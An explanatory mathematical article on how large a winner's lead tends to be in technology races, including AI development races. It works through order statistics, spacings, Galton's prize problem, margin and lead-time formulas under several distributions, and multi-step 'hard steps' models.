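# How large is the winner's lead in a technology race?

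## What does it mean to be ahead in a race, and how is the expected lead calculated?

In a technology race, several parties, such as companies, laboratories or states, each try to be the first to complete the same invention. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to land a person on the Moon, and developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are racing now. Most discussion of races is about who will win rather than by how much. The size of the winner's lead depends largely on how many competitors there are and how widely their progress varies.

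One reason the size of the lead matters is that a winner with a long lead may be able to act alone. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) sketched how one AI project might get between about four months and three years ahead of everyone else, and argued from military history that such a gap could be decisive. Kokotajlo's example is that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, meaning roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. Kokotajlo admits to not being a historian, and the steamship example is favourable to the argument.

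A short lead matters because it limits how long the front-runner can delay and still finish first. A laboratory two years ahead can spend six months looking for faults in its product without losing its lead, but one that is two weeks ahead cannot. Whether competitors become less careful in a close race also depends on their incentives.

### Distance ahead and time ahead

"Ahead" can refer to work done or to time. The *margin* is the difference in progress between the leader and the runner-up on a given date. The *lead time* is the time between the first competitor's finish and the second's. People easily substitute one for the other, but doing so is valid only in a special case.

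Suppose a technology requires 100 units of work, and two competitors each complete 10 units a month, but one starts two months late. Once both have started, the margin stays at 20 units, and the lead time is 20 divided by 10, or two months. Suppose instead that they start together, with the leader completing 10 units a month and the runner-up 8. The leader finishes after ten months, when the runner-up has done 80 units and needs another two and a half months. Dividing the 20-unit margin by the leader's speed would give a lead of only two months, and the same calculation halfway through, when the margin was 10 units, would have given one month. If the runner-up copies the finished design and doubles its speed, the lead time drops to about five weeks. Lead time equals margin divided by speed only when both competitors advance at the same steady rate. Otherwise, it depends on how much work the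 runner-up has left when the winner finishes and how fast the runner-up completes it.

Kokotajlo's own argument ran into this difficulty. Kokotajlo later called the argument wrong in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). If technology as a whole starts to advance ten times as fast, a project needs a margin worth thirty years of work at the old pace to stay three years ahead. If it only keeps its old margin, its lead falls from three years to less than four months.

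Converting speed into time also changes the pattern of the gaps between competitors. In *Crowding at the Front of the Marathon Packs*, Sabhapandit, Majumdar and Redner treated a runner's finishing time as the length of the course divided by the runner's speed. If three competitors cover 10, 8 and 6 units a month, their speeds are evenly spaced, but they finish a 100-unit race after 10, 12.5 and 16.7 months, so the first gap is 2.5 months and the second is 4.2. An assumption about how speeds vary is therefore not equivalent to a similarly worded assumption about how finishing times vary.

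The *relative lead*, which is the lead time divided by the winner's time, is often a useful measure. In the big-city marathons that Sabhapandit and colleagues examined, neighbouring finishers in the first ten places were an average of 20 to 60 seconds apart and the winners took a little over two hours, so the relative lead was less than one per cent.

### A race of three, in numbers

Nobody knows in advance how far each competitor will have got by a given date, so we use a probability distribution to describe how likely each possible amount of progress is. Suppose each competitor's progress follows a uniform distribution, meaning it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The *cumulative distribution function*, F(x), is the probability that a competitor's progress is x or less, so F(70) is 0.7.

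The *tail* of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. The uniform distribution stops at 100. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has no upper limit but thins out very quickly. A distribution with a heavy tail thins out slowly, so very large values are comparatively common.

The simplest models also assume that the competitors' results are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. No competitor is the favourite, and one competitor's result doesn't help predict another's. Both parts of the assumption are doubtful, because real laboratories differ in money and talent and copy each other. It is still the natural starting point because it isolates how large a lead chance alone can produce.

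Suppose three competitors draw 62, 35 and 81. The sorted values, 35, 62 and 81, are the *order statistics* of the sample, which are identified by rank and not by owner. The difference between two neighbouring order statistics is a *spacing*. *Interval Spacing* (Kreider, 2026) describes the theory of spacings as well developed. The margin is the top spacing, which is 19 in this race. Another race might produce draws of 12, 90 and 44, for a margin of 46, or 71, 68 and 20, for a margin of 3.

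Over many such races, the margin averages 25. This is because randomly placed points cut a line into pieces with the same average length, as an online game theory text explains in its *Appendix* on order statistics. Three points make four pieces, so the expected positions are 25, 50 and 75.

The margin in an individual race can be far from that average. To find the full distribution of margins, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019) starts from the joint probability that the leader is at some level, the runner-up is a distance d below and everyone else is lower still, then adds up over all levels. For the three uniform competitors, the probability that the margin exceeds d is (1 − d/100)³. So even though nothing about the competitors changes from race to race, the margin is under 21 in half of all races and over 50 in one out of eight.

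### The two formulas

We can calculate the same average for any distribution by dividing the scale of progress into very thin slices. In any one race, the margin is the total width of the slices between the runner-up and the leader. The average margin over many races is therefore the sum, over all slices, of each slice's width multiplied by the probability that it lies in that gap.

A slice at level x lies in the gap when exactly one competitor is above x and the other N − 1 are below it, where N is the number of competitors. The probability that one particular competitor is above x is 1 − F(x), and the probability that all the rest are below is F(x) multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Any of the N competitors could be the one in front, which brings in a factor of N. Adding up the slices gives

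expected margin = N ∫ F(x)^(N−1) (1 − F(x)) dx

For the race of three, the integral is 100 × (1/3 − 1/4), and multiplying by 3 gives 25, as before.

The expression inside the integral, multiplied by N, is the probability that exactly one competitor gets beyond x. With three uniform competitors, this probability is about 0.10 at level 20, because usually two or three of them have passed it. It rises to 0.44 at level 67, then falls to 0.24 at level 90, because often nobody has got that far. The probability always peaks at the level that each competitor has a 1 in N chance of exceeding. With 100 competitors, that is where the top one per cent of the distribution begins. The height of the peak settles near 0.37 as the number of competitors grows, so the expected margin depends mostly on how wide a range of progress the top 1/N of the distribution covers. How the margin changes when more competitors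 join therefore depends on the shape of the upper tail.

For the lead time, let F(t) be the probability that a given competitor has finished by time t. The winner's lead lasts for as long as exactly one competitor has finished and the other N − 1 have not, so

expected lead time = N ∫ F(t) (1 − F(t))^(N−1) dt

The expression is small early in the race, when probably nobody has finished, and late in the race, when probably several have. If three competitors are each equally likely to finish at any moment in a twelve-month period, the first, second and third finishers take three, six and nine months on average, and the formula gives a lead of three months.

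Both formulas are cases of a result about the gap between any two neighbouring ranks. Okolewski and Papadatos (2022) give this result in *Finite sequences representing expected order statistics* and trace it to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1902. It requires the distribution to have a finite average, which some very heavy-tailed distributions lack.

Because the uniform distribution is symmetrical, it doesn't show how differently the formulas can behave. When a distribution has a long tail of high values, the expected margin may be large if those values measure progress, because the leaders are in the tail. If the values are finishing times, the tail contains the stragglers, who barely affect the gap between first and second. In the marathon data, for example, the main pack finishes between three and six hours, but the gaps among the front-runners depend on how closely finishers are packed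 at the fast end.

### Galton's prize money

Pearson was answering a question that the English scientist Francis Galton had asked in *Biometrika* (1902) about how an organiser should divide £100 in prize money between the first and second competitors. Galton thought each prize should be proportional to how far its recipient surpassed the third competitor, who gets nothing. If the top three marks are 90, 80 and 75, the winner is 15 above third place and the runner-up is 5 above it, so the winner should get £75 and the runner-up £25.

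To find the usual proportion, Galton assumed that merit follows a bell curve, divided the curve into one equally probable interval per competitor, and placed a competitor in the middle of each. The winner's share was 66.7 per cent with three competitors, 72.8 with ten, 74.5 with a hundred, and still only 75.4 with a hundred thousand. Galton therefore recommended a first prize about three times the second. A three-to-one ratio of prizes means that the gap between first and second is about twice the gap between second and third.

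Galton's advice on prizes has not lasted well. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, call his answer somewhat arbitrary because he never said what the organiser wanted to achieve. In their model, an organiser who wants to maximise total effort should often put all the money into a single first prize. They still credit Galton with pioneering the study of contests and the use of order statistics.

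Galton asked mathematicians to take the problem further, and Pearson did so in the same issue. Where Galton had put every competitor in a typical position, Pearson treated them as a random sample, so that even the best of a small group might be mediocre. He derived the general formula for the average gap between neighbours. W. F. Sheppard derived it independently after Pearson described the problem to him. Sheppard also noticed that the average gaps are successive terms of a binomial expansion. This is the slice argument in another form, because the number of competitors below any given level of merit follows the same law as the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses.

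In the exact theory, the first of 100 competitors drawn from a normal distribution is on average about 0.36 standard deviations ahead of the second, and the second is about 0.20 ahead of the third. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. If it were ten months' worth of work, the leader would on average be about three and a half months' work ahead of the runner-up. Galton's shortcut gives leads of 0.41 and 0.21 standard deviations, as Pearson later reported in *Life of Francis Galton*.

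In the middle of the same field, the 50th and 51st competitors are only 0.025 standard deviations apart, about a fourteenth of the gap at the top. Pearson thought this explained why geniuses stand so far from everyone else, but an assumed bell curve is weak support for such a large claim. It is safer to infer that a wide gap between first and second needs no special cause. Competitors are sparse at the extremes, so even a field of evenly matched competitors will tend to produce a winner who looks set apart.

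Galton also compared the theory with real marks, from 300 lists of Civil Service examination results. The winner's share averaged 73.4 per cent, close to the prediction, and Galton admitted to having "lived for a few days in a fool's paradise" before checking the individual lists. Their shares were spread almost evenly from 50 per cent, where first and second tie, to 100 per cent, where second and third tie, so the average was a poor guide to any single examination. The average matched the theory because in a large field, for the normal distribution and many others, the share is about equally likely to fall anywhere between those limits, which gives an average of 75 per cent. Galton wrongly concluded that the match was a coincidence.

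Galton observed that few horses run in the Derby, but they are the best of many, because owners keep a horse at home if trials show it has no chance. He called the larger group the "virtual" competitors and thought its size was the right number to use. Similarly, the five companies at the front of a technology race may be the top five of a hundred that considered entering, rather than five independent draws. N would then be 100 instead of 5.

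## How does the leader's margin change as competitors are added?

Suppose each competitor's score is its progress on a fixed date, drawn independently from the same distribution. (Treating finishing times as random instead can give different answers.) In the race of three with scores of 35, 62 and 81, the margin is 19. A fourth competitor who scores 50 leaves the margin unchanged. One who scores 70 takes second place and cuts it to 11. One who scores 90 takes the lead by 9, and one who scores 130, if the distribution allows it, leads by 49.

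A new competitor's chances of taking first or second place don't depend on the distribution from which the competitors' results are drawn. *Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (Schehr and Majumdar, 2013) shows that the k-th draw is the largest so far with probability 1/k, because each of the k draws is equally likely to be the largest. A fourth competitor therefore takes the lead a quarter of the time, takes second place a quarter of the time, and has no effect on the margin half the time. A hundredth competitor has no effect 98 times out of 100.

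What matters is how much the margin changes in the other cases. Let A be the average gap between first and second once the newcomer has joined, and B the average gap between second and third. If the newcomer takes the lead, the old margin becomes the gap between second and third, so the margin changes from B to A on average. If the newcomer takes second place, the old margin was the sum of both gaps, so it falls from A + B to A. These two events are equally likely, each with probability 1/N in a field that has grown to N, and the net effect is

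change in expected margin = (A − 2B) / N

Adding a competitor widens the winner's expected margin over second place if that margin is, on average, more than twice the gap between second and third, and narrows it if it is less than twice that gap. Galton's three-to-one ratio of first to second prize corresponds to a margin of exactly twice the gap. With 100 competitors drawn from a normal distribution, the average margin is about 1.8 times the gap, so adding another competitor still narrows it, but only slightly.

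### How quickly the tail thins out

The general formula for the expected margin becomes easier to use after a small rearrangement. Let f(x) be the probability density, which measures how thickly competitors cluster around level x, and define

r(x) = (1 − F(x)) / f(x)

The numerator is the share of competitors beyond x, and the denominator is the rate at which that share falls as x increases. If the share kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero after a further distance r(x), so we call r(x) the run-out distance. Engineers call its reciprocal the hazard rate.

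The density of the leader's progress is N f(x) F(x)^(N−1), because one competitor must be at x and the other N − 1 below it. Multiplying this by r(x) gives N F(x)^(N−1) (1 − F(x)), which is the expression inside the general formula. So

expected margin = average of r(x) at the leader's position

Adding competitors moves the leader's likely position further out. If the run-out distance gets shorter further out, the expected margin falls with every added competitor. If the distance stays the same, so does the margin, and if it gets longer, the margin grows. This holds for small fields as well as large ones, so it applies to technology races, few of which have hundreds of competitors.

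### A ceiling on progress

For a uniform distribution on an interval of width W, the density is 1/W, and r(x) is the distance from x to the top of the interval. The leader is therefore as far from the runner-up, on average, as from the top. As in the race of three, the N + 1 pieces of the interval have the same average length, so the expected margin is W/(N + 1).

The leader's average margin shrinks as competitors are added, from a third of the interval with two competitors to about one per cent of it with 100.

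A ceiling has a weaker effect if few competitors get near it, and little effect if the field is also small. In one example from Sabhapandit and colleagues, the density of finishing times rises in proportion to the distance from the edge. Reversing the scale gives a distribution of progress whose density falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. The run-out distance is then half the distance to the ceiling. The expected margin falls from 27 per cent of the interval with two competitors to 4.4 per cent with 100, and halving it takes about four times as many competitors instead of twice as many.

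### The normal distribution

The normal distribution has no ceiling, but its run-out distance still gets shorter. It is 1.25 standard deviations (σ) at the average, 0.66σ at one standard deviation above it, 0.42σ at two and 0.30σ at three. Far above the average, it is close to σ divided by the number of standard deviations. The leader of a large field is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm, which gives

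expected margin ≈ σ / √(2 ln N)

*Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* arrives at the same scale by a longer route, from the limiting distribution of the maximum.

The approximation is a little low for fields of realistic size, giving 0.47σ for ten competitors and 0.33σ for 100. *Order statistics for normal distributions* gives an exact integral for the expected score at each rank, which a computer can evaluate easily. With ten competitors, the leader averages 1.539σ above the mean and the runner-up 1.001σ, so the expected margin is 0.54σ. The margin is 1.13σ for two competitors, 0.67σ for five and 0.36σ for 100.

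Under a normal distribution, the first few added competitors narrow the leader's margin the most. Going from two competitors to five reduces the margin by about 40 per cent, while going from ten to 100 reduces it by only a third. Even with a million competitors, the leader would be about 0.20σ ahead on average.

### The exponential distribution

If progress follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x/m). The density at x is that probability divided by m, so the run-out distance is m at every level. The expected margin is therefore m for any number of competitors above one.

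This is because the exponential distribution is *memoryless*. The probability that a competitor who has passed x will also pass x + y is e^(−(x+y)/m) divided by e^(−x/m), or e^(−y/m), which doesn't depend on x. A competitor known to have reached 50 therefore has the same expected further progress as one known only to have started.

Given the runner-up's position, we know only that the leader is past it. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the leader's distance beyond that point is a fresh exponential draw with mean m, however many competitors are further back. Schehr and Majumdar confirm that the whole distribution of the margin, not only its average, is the same for every N.

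The same argument applies to the gaps further down. Two competitors are ahead of third place, and the nearer of two exponential draws is m/2 away on average, so the gap between second and third averages m/2. The gap between third and fourth averages m/3, and so on. The gap between first and second is on average twice the gap between second and third, so the gains from newcomers who take the lead cancel the losses from newcomers who take second place.

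Nagaraja, Bharath and Zhang (2014), in *Spacings around an order statistic*, write each exponential order statistic as a sum of such independent gaps. Adding the average gaps gives the leader's expected progress, m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). As the number of competitors grows from two to 100, the leader's expected progress rises from 1.5m to 5.2m and the runner-up's from 0.5m to 4.2m. The expected margin stays at m, but it falls from two thirds of the leader's expected progress to about a fifth.

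### Power laws

In a power law with exponent α and minimum 1, the probability of exceeding x is x^(−α). With α = 2, a quarter of competitors exceed 2 and one in 100 exceeds 10. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The density is α x^(−α−1), so the run-out distance is x/α, which grows in proportion to the progress already made. Averaging over the leader's position gives

expected margin = (expected maximum) / α

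When α = 2, the leader's expected margin is half their expected progress, regardless of the number of competitors, N. The leader's expected progress grows roughly in proportion to N^(1/α), so the margin does too. With α = 2, four times as many competitors means about twice the margin. The expected margin is 1.33 for two competitors, 2.03 for five, 2.84 for ten and 8.87 for 100.

The average gap between first and second place is 2α/(α − 1) times the average gap between second and third. This ratio is 4 when α = 2 and 2.5 when α = 5. It is always above the threshold of two in the rule for newcomers, so adding competitors widens the leader's margin on average, though only slightly when α is large.

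If α is 1 or less, the expected maximum and the expected margin are both infinite, even with only two competitors. Each race still has a finite margin, but the average margin over more and more races would never settle on a value, because eventually one margin would be large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

The ratio of the leader's progress to the runner-up's has the same distribution for any number of competitors, N. The logarithm of a power-law variable with minimum 1 follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Because exponential distributions are memoryless, the gap between the two largest logarithms follows that same distribution for every N. The probability that the ratio exceeds q is therefore q^(−α). With α = 2, the leader has got at least 1.41 times as far as the runner-up in half of all races, and more than twice as far in a quarter of them. The formula also holds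 when α is 1 or less.

The effect of adding competitors depends on the scale on which we measure progress. If the number of units of work completed follows a power law across competitors, the expected margin in units grows with the size of the field, but the expected margin in the logarithm of units stays constant. Both measurements are correct, and which one matters depends on what we want to learn from the margin. A military advantage might depend on the ratio of two capabilities, while the time needed to catch up depends on how the work is done.

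Kreider (2026), in *A Spacing Estimator*, approximates expected gaps by converting evenly spaced probabilities into levels of progress, much as Galton did. The estimate is exact for the exponential distribution but can be much too low for distributions with heavy tails. Kreider found that it fell up to 18 per cent short for a power law with α = 4. The shortfall is larger with α = 2, where the formula gives 5.0 instead of 8.87 for the top gap among 100 competitors. This happens because the formula reflects a typical leader, while a few runaway winners account for much of the average.

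### The cases compared

Comparing these results requires a common scale. Samples from a more dispersed distribution have larger spacings (Kochar 1999), so a wide uniform distribution can produce larger margins than a narrow power law. The table uses the expected margin in a race of two as its scale, which is the average difference between two randomly chosen competitors. The standard deviation is the usual choice, but it is infinite for a power law with α = 2. Each cell gives the expected margin in the distribution's own unit, then as a percentage of the two-competitor margin.

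| Distribution of progress | Unit | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | width of the interval | 0.333 (100%) | 0.167 (50%) | 0.091 (27%) | 0.0099 (3%) |
| Normal | standard deviation | 1.13 (100%) | 0.67 (59%) | 0.54 (48%) | 0.36 (32%) |
| Exponential | mean | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) |
| Lognormal, log-spread 1 | median | 1.72 (100%) | 2.15 (125%) | 2.58 (150%) | 4.59 (267%) |
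| Power law, α = 2 | minimum | 1.33 (100%) | 2.03 (152%) | 2.84 (213%) | 8.87 (666%) |

The uniform, exponential and power-law entries come from closed formulas, and the normal and lognormal entries come from evaluating the general formula numerically. Changing the common scale would multiply every entry in a row by the same constant, so the pattern along each row doesn't depend on the scale.

With five competitors, the percentages range from 50 to 152, a factor of about three. With 100 competitors, they range from 3 to 666, a factor of more than 200. The shape of the distribution therefore affects the leader's margin far more in a large field than in a small one.

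### The lognormal distribution

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Progress is lognormal when it is the product of many independent factors, such as talent, money and luck. The log-spread is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a log-spread of 1, a competitor one standard deviation above the median has made 2.7 times the median progress.

The lognormal tail is heavier than the exponential tail but lighter than any power-law tail, and the lognormal margins in the table grow at a rate between the other two. When the number of competitors rises from ten to 100, the lognormal margin grows by a factor of 1.8 and the power-law margin by a factor of 3.1.

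Which distribution's margin grows faster can depend on the parameters. With α = 5, the power law's margin only slightly more than doubles as the field grows from two competitors to 100, so the lognormal margin grows faster over that range. The power law eventually overtakes the lognormal, but perhaps only in fields much larger than any real race.

With a lognormal distribution, the expected margin can also shrink and then grow as competitors are added. The run-out distance gets shorter at low levels of progress and longer at high ones, and the turning point depends on the log-spread. With a log-spread of 0.5, the expected margin is 0.63 times the median for two competitors, 0.56 for both five and ten, and 0.63 again for 100. With a log-spread of 0.25, the run-out distance keeps getting shorter until a level that only about one competitor in several thousand exceeds. A distribution with a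 mathematically heavy tail can therefore still produce narrower margins as competitors join, for any number of competitors likely in practice.

### Three classes of extremes

The average of many independent draws approaches a bell curve for almost any starting distribution. The distribution of the largest draw similarly approaches one of three shapes, depending only on the upper tail of the starting distribution.

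The *Weibull* class covers distributions with a ceiling, such as the uniform, whose density near the ceiling varies as a power of the distance to it. The *Fréchet* class covers distributions whose tails fall off as a power law. The *Gumbel* class covers distributions whose tails thin out faster than any power law, such as the normal, exponential and lognormal.

Schehr and Majumdar derive the corresponding limits for the gaps. In each class, the leader's margin in a large field is a scale, b, that depends on the number of competitors, N, multiplied by a random quantity whose distribution does not depend on N.

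In the Gumbel class, the leader's margin is approximately exponential with mean b, so the probability that it exceeds d is close to e^(−d/b), even if progress itself follows a bell curve. The scale b depends on the level that one competitor exceeds on average. It is the average distance by which a competitor who has passed that level exceeds it.

Within the Gumbel class, adding competitors can narrow the leader's margin, widen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how fast the distribution's tail falls off. For tails that fall off like e^(−x^δ), *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* gives the margin a scale of (1/δ)(ln N)^(1/δ − 1), where N is the number of competitors. As N grows, the scale shrinks if δ is 2, as in a bell curve, and stays constant if δ is 1. If δ is 1/2, the scale is 2 ln N, which doubles between 10 and 100 competitors.

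In the Fréchet class, the scale b grows as N^(1/α), and the probability of a margin greater than d falls as (d/b)^(−α) for large d. This is the same exponent as in the distribution of progress, so the margins are also heavy-tailed. In the Weibull class, b shrinks as a power of N. For the uniform distribution, b is close to W/N, and the random quantity is again exponential with mean 1. Other distributions in this class have different limiting shapes, but the margin always shrinks towards zero because progress has a ceiling.

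The classes also differ in whether the other competitors' progress helps to predict the leader's margin. In the Gumbel class, Nagaraja and colleagues find that the top gaps become independent of each other as the field grows, so the gap between second and third doesn't help to predict the gap between first and second. In the Fréchet class, the gaps remain dependent. The leader's progress equals the runner-up's progress multiplied by an independent random ratio, so the margin tends to be larger when the runner-up is exceptional.

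These limits describe races with many competitors. According to *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, the distribution of the maximum approaches its limit so slowly that the limit is hard to see in simulations or experiments. For a race of five or ten competitors, the exact formula is more reliable than the limits, and the classes mainly help explain why the rows of the table diverge.

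### How much individual races vary

The expected margin is a poor prediction for any single race. If the margin is exponentially distributed, its standard deviation equals its mean. Half of all races then have a margin below 0.69 times the mean. About one in ten has a margin below a tenth of the mean, and about one in 20 has a margin at least three times the mean.

Margins vary slightly less when competitors are drawn from a uniform distribution. Kreider gives the variance as N/(N + 2) times the squared mean, so the standard deviation is 71 per cent of the mean for two competitors and 99 per cent for 100. With a normal distribution, the margin averages 0.67σ for five competitors, with a standard deviation of 0.56σ, and 0.54σ for ten, with a standard deviation of 0.46σ. An observer would need more than 100 races of each size to be reasonably confident that the average margin was smaller with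 ten competitors than with five. There have been far fewer comparable technology races than that.

Power-law margins vary much more. With α = 2, their standard deviation is infinite for any number of competitors. Among 100 competitors, the median margin is about 3.3 and the average is 8.87, and only about a quarter of races exceed the average. Someone who saw only a few such races would probably greatly underestimate the average margin. The average is also the wrong number for predicting a single race.

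All of this assumes that competitors' results are independent. *Dynamically emergent correlations in Brownian particles subject to simultaneous non-Poissonian resetting protocols* (de Mauro, Biroli and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general theory of extremes exists for strongly correlated variables. It solves one case, in which particles wander independently from a common starting point until a random event sends them all back at once. Their positions are correlated because all the particles have had the same unknown time to spread out. Given that time, the positions are independent draws from a normal distribution. The expected margin is therefore the margin for independent standard normal draws multiplied by the average spread, and adding particles reduces it by the same percentages as in the table.

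Good or bad luck that affects every competitor equally doesn't change the margin, so only the part of each result that is unique to one competitor matters. If results are normally distributed and every pair of competitors has a correlation of ρ, the expected margin is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent competitors with the same standard deviation. A correlation of 0.75 would cut the expected margin between two competitors from 1.13σ to 0.56σ, and the margin among 100 from 0.36σ to 0.18σ.

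## What changes when the finishing times are random instead of the progress?

The margins in progress compared how far competitors had got by a fixed date. In many races, the finish line is the same for everyone, but the time taken to reach it varies. The winner then has the smallest value in the sample instead of the largest, so the lead depends mainly on the lower end of the distribution of finishing times.

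The run-out distance has a counterpart for finishing times. Define

g(t) = F(t) / f(t)

where f(t) is the density of finishing times. The same rearrangement as for the margin then gives

expected lead time = average of g(t) at the winner's finishing time

Adding competitors makes the winner finish earlier. Progress can have no upper limit, but nobody can finish before the race starts. As the field grows, the winner's and runner-up's times both approach the earliest possible finish, so the expected lead time eventually shrinks towards zero for any distribution of finishing times with a finite average.

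Adding competitors may not shrink the expected lead until the field is very large. Suppose each competitor has a 1 per cent chance of finding a shortcut that takes one year, and otherwise takes exactly ten years. The winner has a lead only if exactly one competitor finds the shortcut. The expected lead is about two months with two competitors, 3.3 years with 100, and less than four months with 500.

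### Lead times for the four distributions

If finishing times follow an exponential distribution with mean θ, the first finish among N competitors comes N times as fast as a single competitor's would, after θ/N on average. Because the distribution is memoryless, the remaining N − 1 competitors are then no closer to finishing than when they started, and the quickest of them needs a further θ/(N − 1). So

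expected winning time = θ/N

expected lead time = θ/(N − 1)

With exponential finishing times, the winner's average lead shrinks as competitors are added, whereas with exponential progress the average margin stayed the same. Both results come from the average gaps in the sum that Nagaraja and colleagues use, which grow from θ/N, between zero and the smallest value, to θ, between the two largest. The margin in progress is the last of these gaps, and the lead time is the second, between the two smallest values. With 100 competitors, the winner beats the runner-up by about 1 per cent of θ on average, while the last finisher trails the one before by θ.

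The uniform and normal distributions are symmetric, so the average gap at the bottom equals the average gap at the top, and the earlier formulas still hold.

Power-law times behave very differently from power-law progress. With exponent α and a minimum time of 1, the heavy tail contains competitors who take extraordinarily long, and they have all lost. The fast end is an abrupt edge at 1, where finishers are most crowded. Once the winner has finished at time t, the probability that a particular rival takes more than q times as long is q^(−α), and the probability that all N − 1 rivals do is q^(−(N−1)α). Averaging the runner-up's delay gives

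expected lead time = (expected winning time) / ((N − 1)α − 1)

provided that (N − 1)α is greater than 1. Each cell below gives the expected lead time in the distribution's own unit, then as a percentage of the lead with two competitors.

| Distribution of finishing times | Unit | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | standard deviation | 1.13 (100%) | 0.67 (59%) | 0.54 (48%) | 0.36 (32%) |
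| Uniform | width of the interval | 0.333 (100%) | 0.167 (50%) | 0.091 (27%) | 0.0099 (3%) |
| Exponential | mean | 1.00 (100%) | 0.25 (25%) | 0.11 (11%) | 0.010 (1%) |
| Power law, α = 2 | minimum | 1.33 (100%) | 0.16 (12%) | 0.062 (5%) | 0.0051 (0.4%) |

The two-competitor figures are the same as for progress, because two values have only one gap between them. As more competitors are added, the lead shrinks fastest under the power law, which gave the fastest-growing margin when progress was random. The lead shrinks most slowly under the normal distribution, because it is the only one of the four that thins out gradually toward short finishing times. The normal distribution allows negative finishing times, but this hardly matters if the average is several standard deviations above zero.

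### Counting the steps

A more general rule covers technologies that take several steps. Suppose that for small t the probability of finishing by time t is close to ct^k, where c and k are constants. The density is then kct^(k−1), and dividing one by the other gives g(t) = t/k. In a large field the winner finishes early enough for this to be accurate, so

expected lead time ≈ (expected winning time) / k

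The number k can be interpreted as the number of uncertain steps between start and finish. Suppose a competitor must complete k steps in sequence and has a constant chance λ per year of completing whichever step it is working on. The probability of completing all k within a short time t is about (λt)^k / k!. The factor (λt)^k is roughly the chance that k independent events all happen within that time, and we divide by k! because only one of the k! possible orders is correct.

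Lawley (2020) proved a general version of this rule in *Extreme first passage times for random walks on networks*. It applies to many independent searchers, such as molecules moving through a cell, that hop from site to site until one reaches a target. If the steps have different rates, the product of the rates replaces λ^k and the exponent stays the same. Lawley's formula for the average arrival time at each rank gives the second arrival an average time 1 + 1/k times that of the first, as in the rule above.

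The physicist Brandon Carter used the same power of t in 1983 to argue that human evolution depended on only one or two very unlikely steps, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) recounts. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) adds that requiring the steps to happen in a particular order changes only the constant in front, not the exponent. So two uncertain tasks that a laboratory can pursue side by side still count as two if it needs both.

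A winner's history may reveal little about which steps were hard. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), when a sequence of hard steps happens to fit into a limited time, each step takes the same time on average regardless of its difficulty. This applies to the winner of a very large race, because it got through every hard step unusually quickly.

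If there are several routes to the technology, k is the number of steps on the shortest one. Lawley shows that with enough searchers, changing the rest of the network does not affect the fastest arrivals. If one route has three hard steps and another has ten easy ones, most competitors working alone might do better on the ten-step route, but in a large enough field the winner will be someone who completed the three hard steps unusually quickly.

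For equal steps, Lawley's result holds only when N is much larger than k!, which is 2 for two steps, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. Unequal steps make the requirement stricter. If one of two steps is ten times as fast as the other, N has to be much larger than 20. In a smaller field, the fast step has little effect, so the race resembles a one-step race more closely.

The rule also needs adjusting if the technology takes some minimum time regardless of luck, such as the time to build a reactor or run a clinical trial. Lawley's extension to such cases measures time from the earliest possible finish. If a two-step technology takes at least six years and the winner takes seven on average, the expected lead in a large field is about six months, instead of the three and a half years the unadjusted rule would give.

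### Five competitors with an average of ten years

If a technology depends on a single random breakthrough, and each of five competitors would need ten years on average to make it alone, the first finishes after two years on average and leads the second by an average of 2.5 years. The lead follows an exponential distribution, so half of all leads are shorter than 1.7 years and one in ten is longer than 5.8. The lead is also independent of when the winner finishes, so an early win doesn't suggest a short lead.

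Suppose instead that the technology takes 25 equal steps averaging 0.4 years each. Quick and slow steps partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a competitor's total time falls from ten years to 10/√25, or two years. The total is close to normally distributed because it is the sum of many independent steps. For a normal distribution, the expected lead is 0.67 standard deviations, which is about 1.3 years here. The exact distribution has a slightly shorter tail on the fast side, which reduces the lead to about 1.2 years.

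| Equal steps | Standard deviation (years) | Expected winning time (years) | Expected lead time (years) | Lead as share of winning time | Large-field rule, 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 125% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 39% | 20% |
| 25 | 2 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 15% | 4% |

With only five competitors, the rule gets the direction right but underestimates the lead, by a factor of almost four when there are 25 steps. The rule is more accurate with more competitors. For two steps and 100 competitors, the lead is 53 per cent of the winning time, close to the predicted 50 per cent.

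The expected lead is almost the same whether the race has one step or five, although the winner takes nearly three times as long with five. Adding steps reduces the variation between competitors, which shortens the lead, but it also makes very early finishes rarer, which lengthens it. With few competitors, these effects roughly cancel over this range.

With 100 competitors, the comparison reverses. The expected lead is about five weeks when development takes a single breakthrough and about six months when it takes 25 steps. So whether a long development process produces closer finishes than a sudden breakthrough depends on the number of competitors, even when the average time is the same.

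### From speeds to times

Competitors may also differ in how fast they work. If each works at its own constant speed v on a project of size D, its finishing time is D/v, as Sabhapandit and colleagues assumed for marathon runners. The fastest competitor finishes first, so if the speed distribution has a heavy upper tail, that tail is at the winning end.

Suppose speeds follow a power law with exponent α and a minimum of 1. A competitor finishes by time t if its speed is at least D/t, which has probability (t/D)^α. The finishing times therefore follow the t^k rule exactly, with k = α, up to the slowest possible time D. For any number of competitors, the expected lead time is the expected winning time divided by α.

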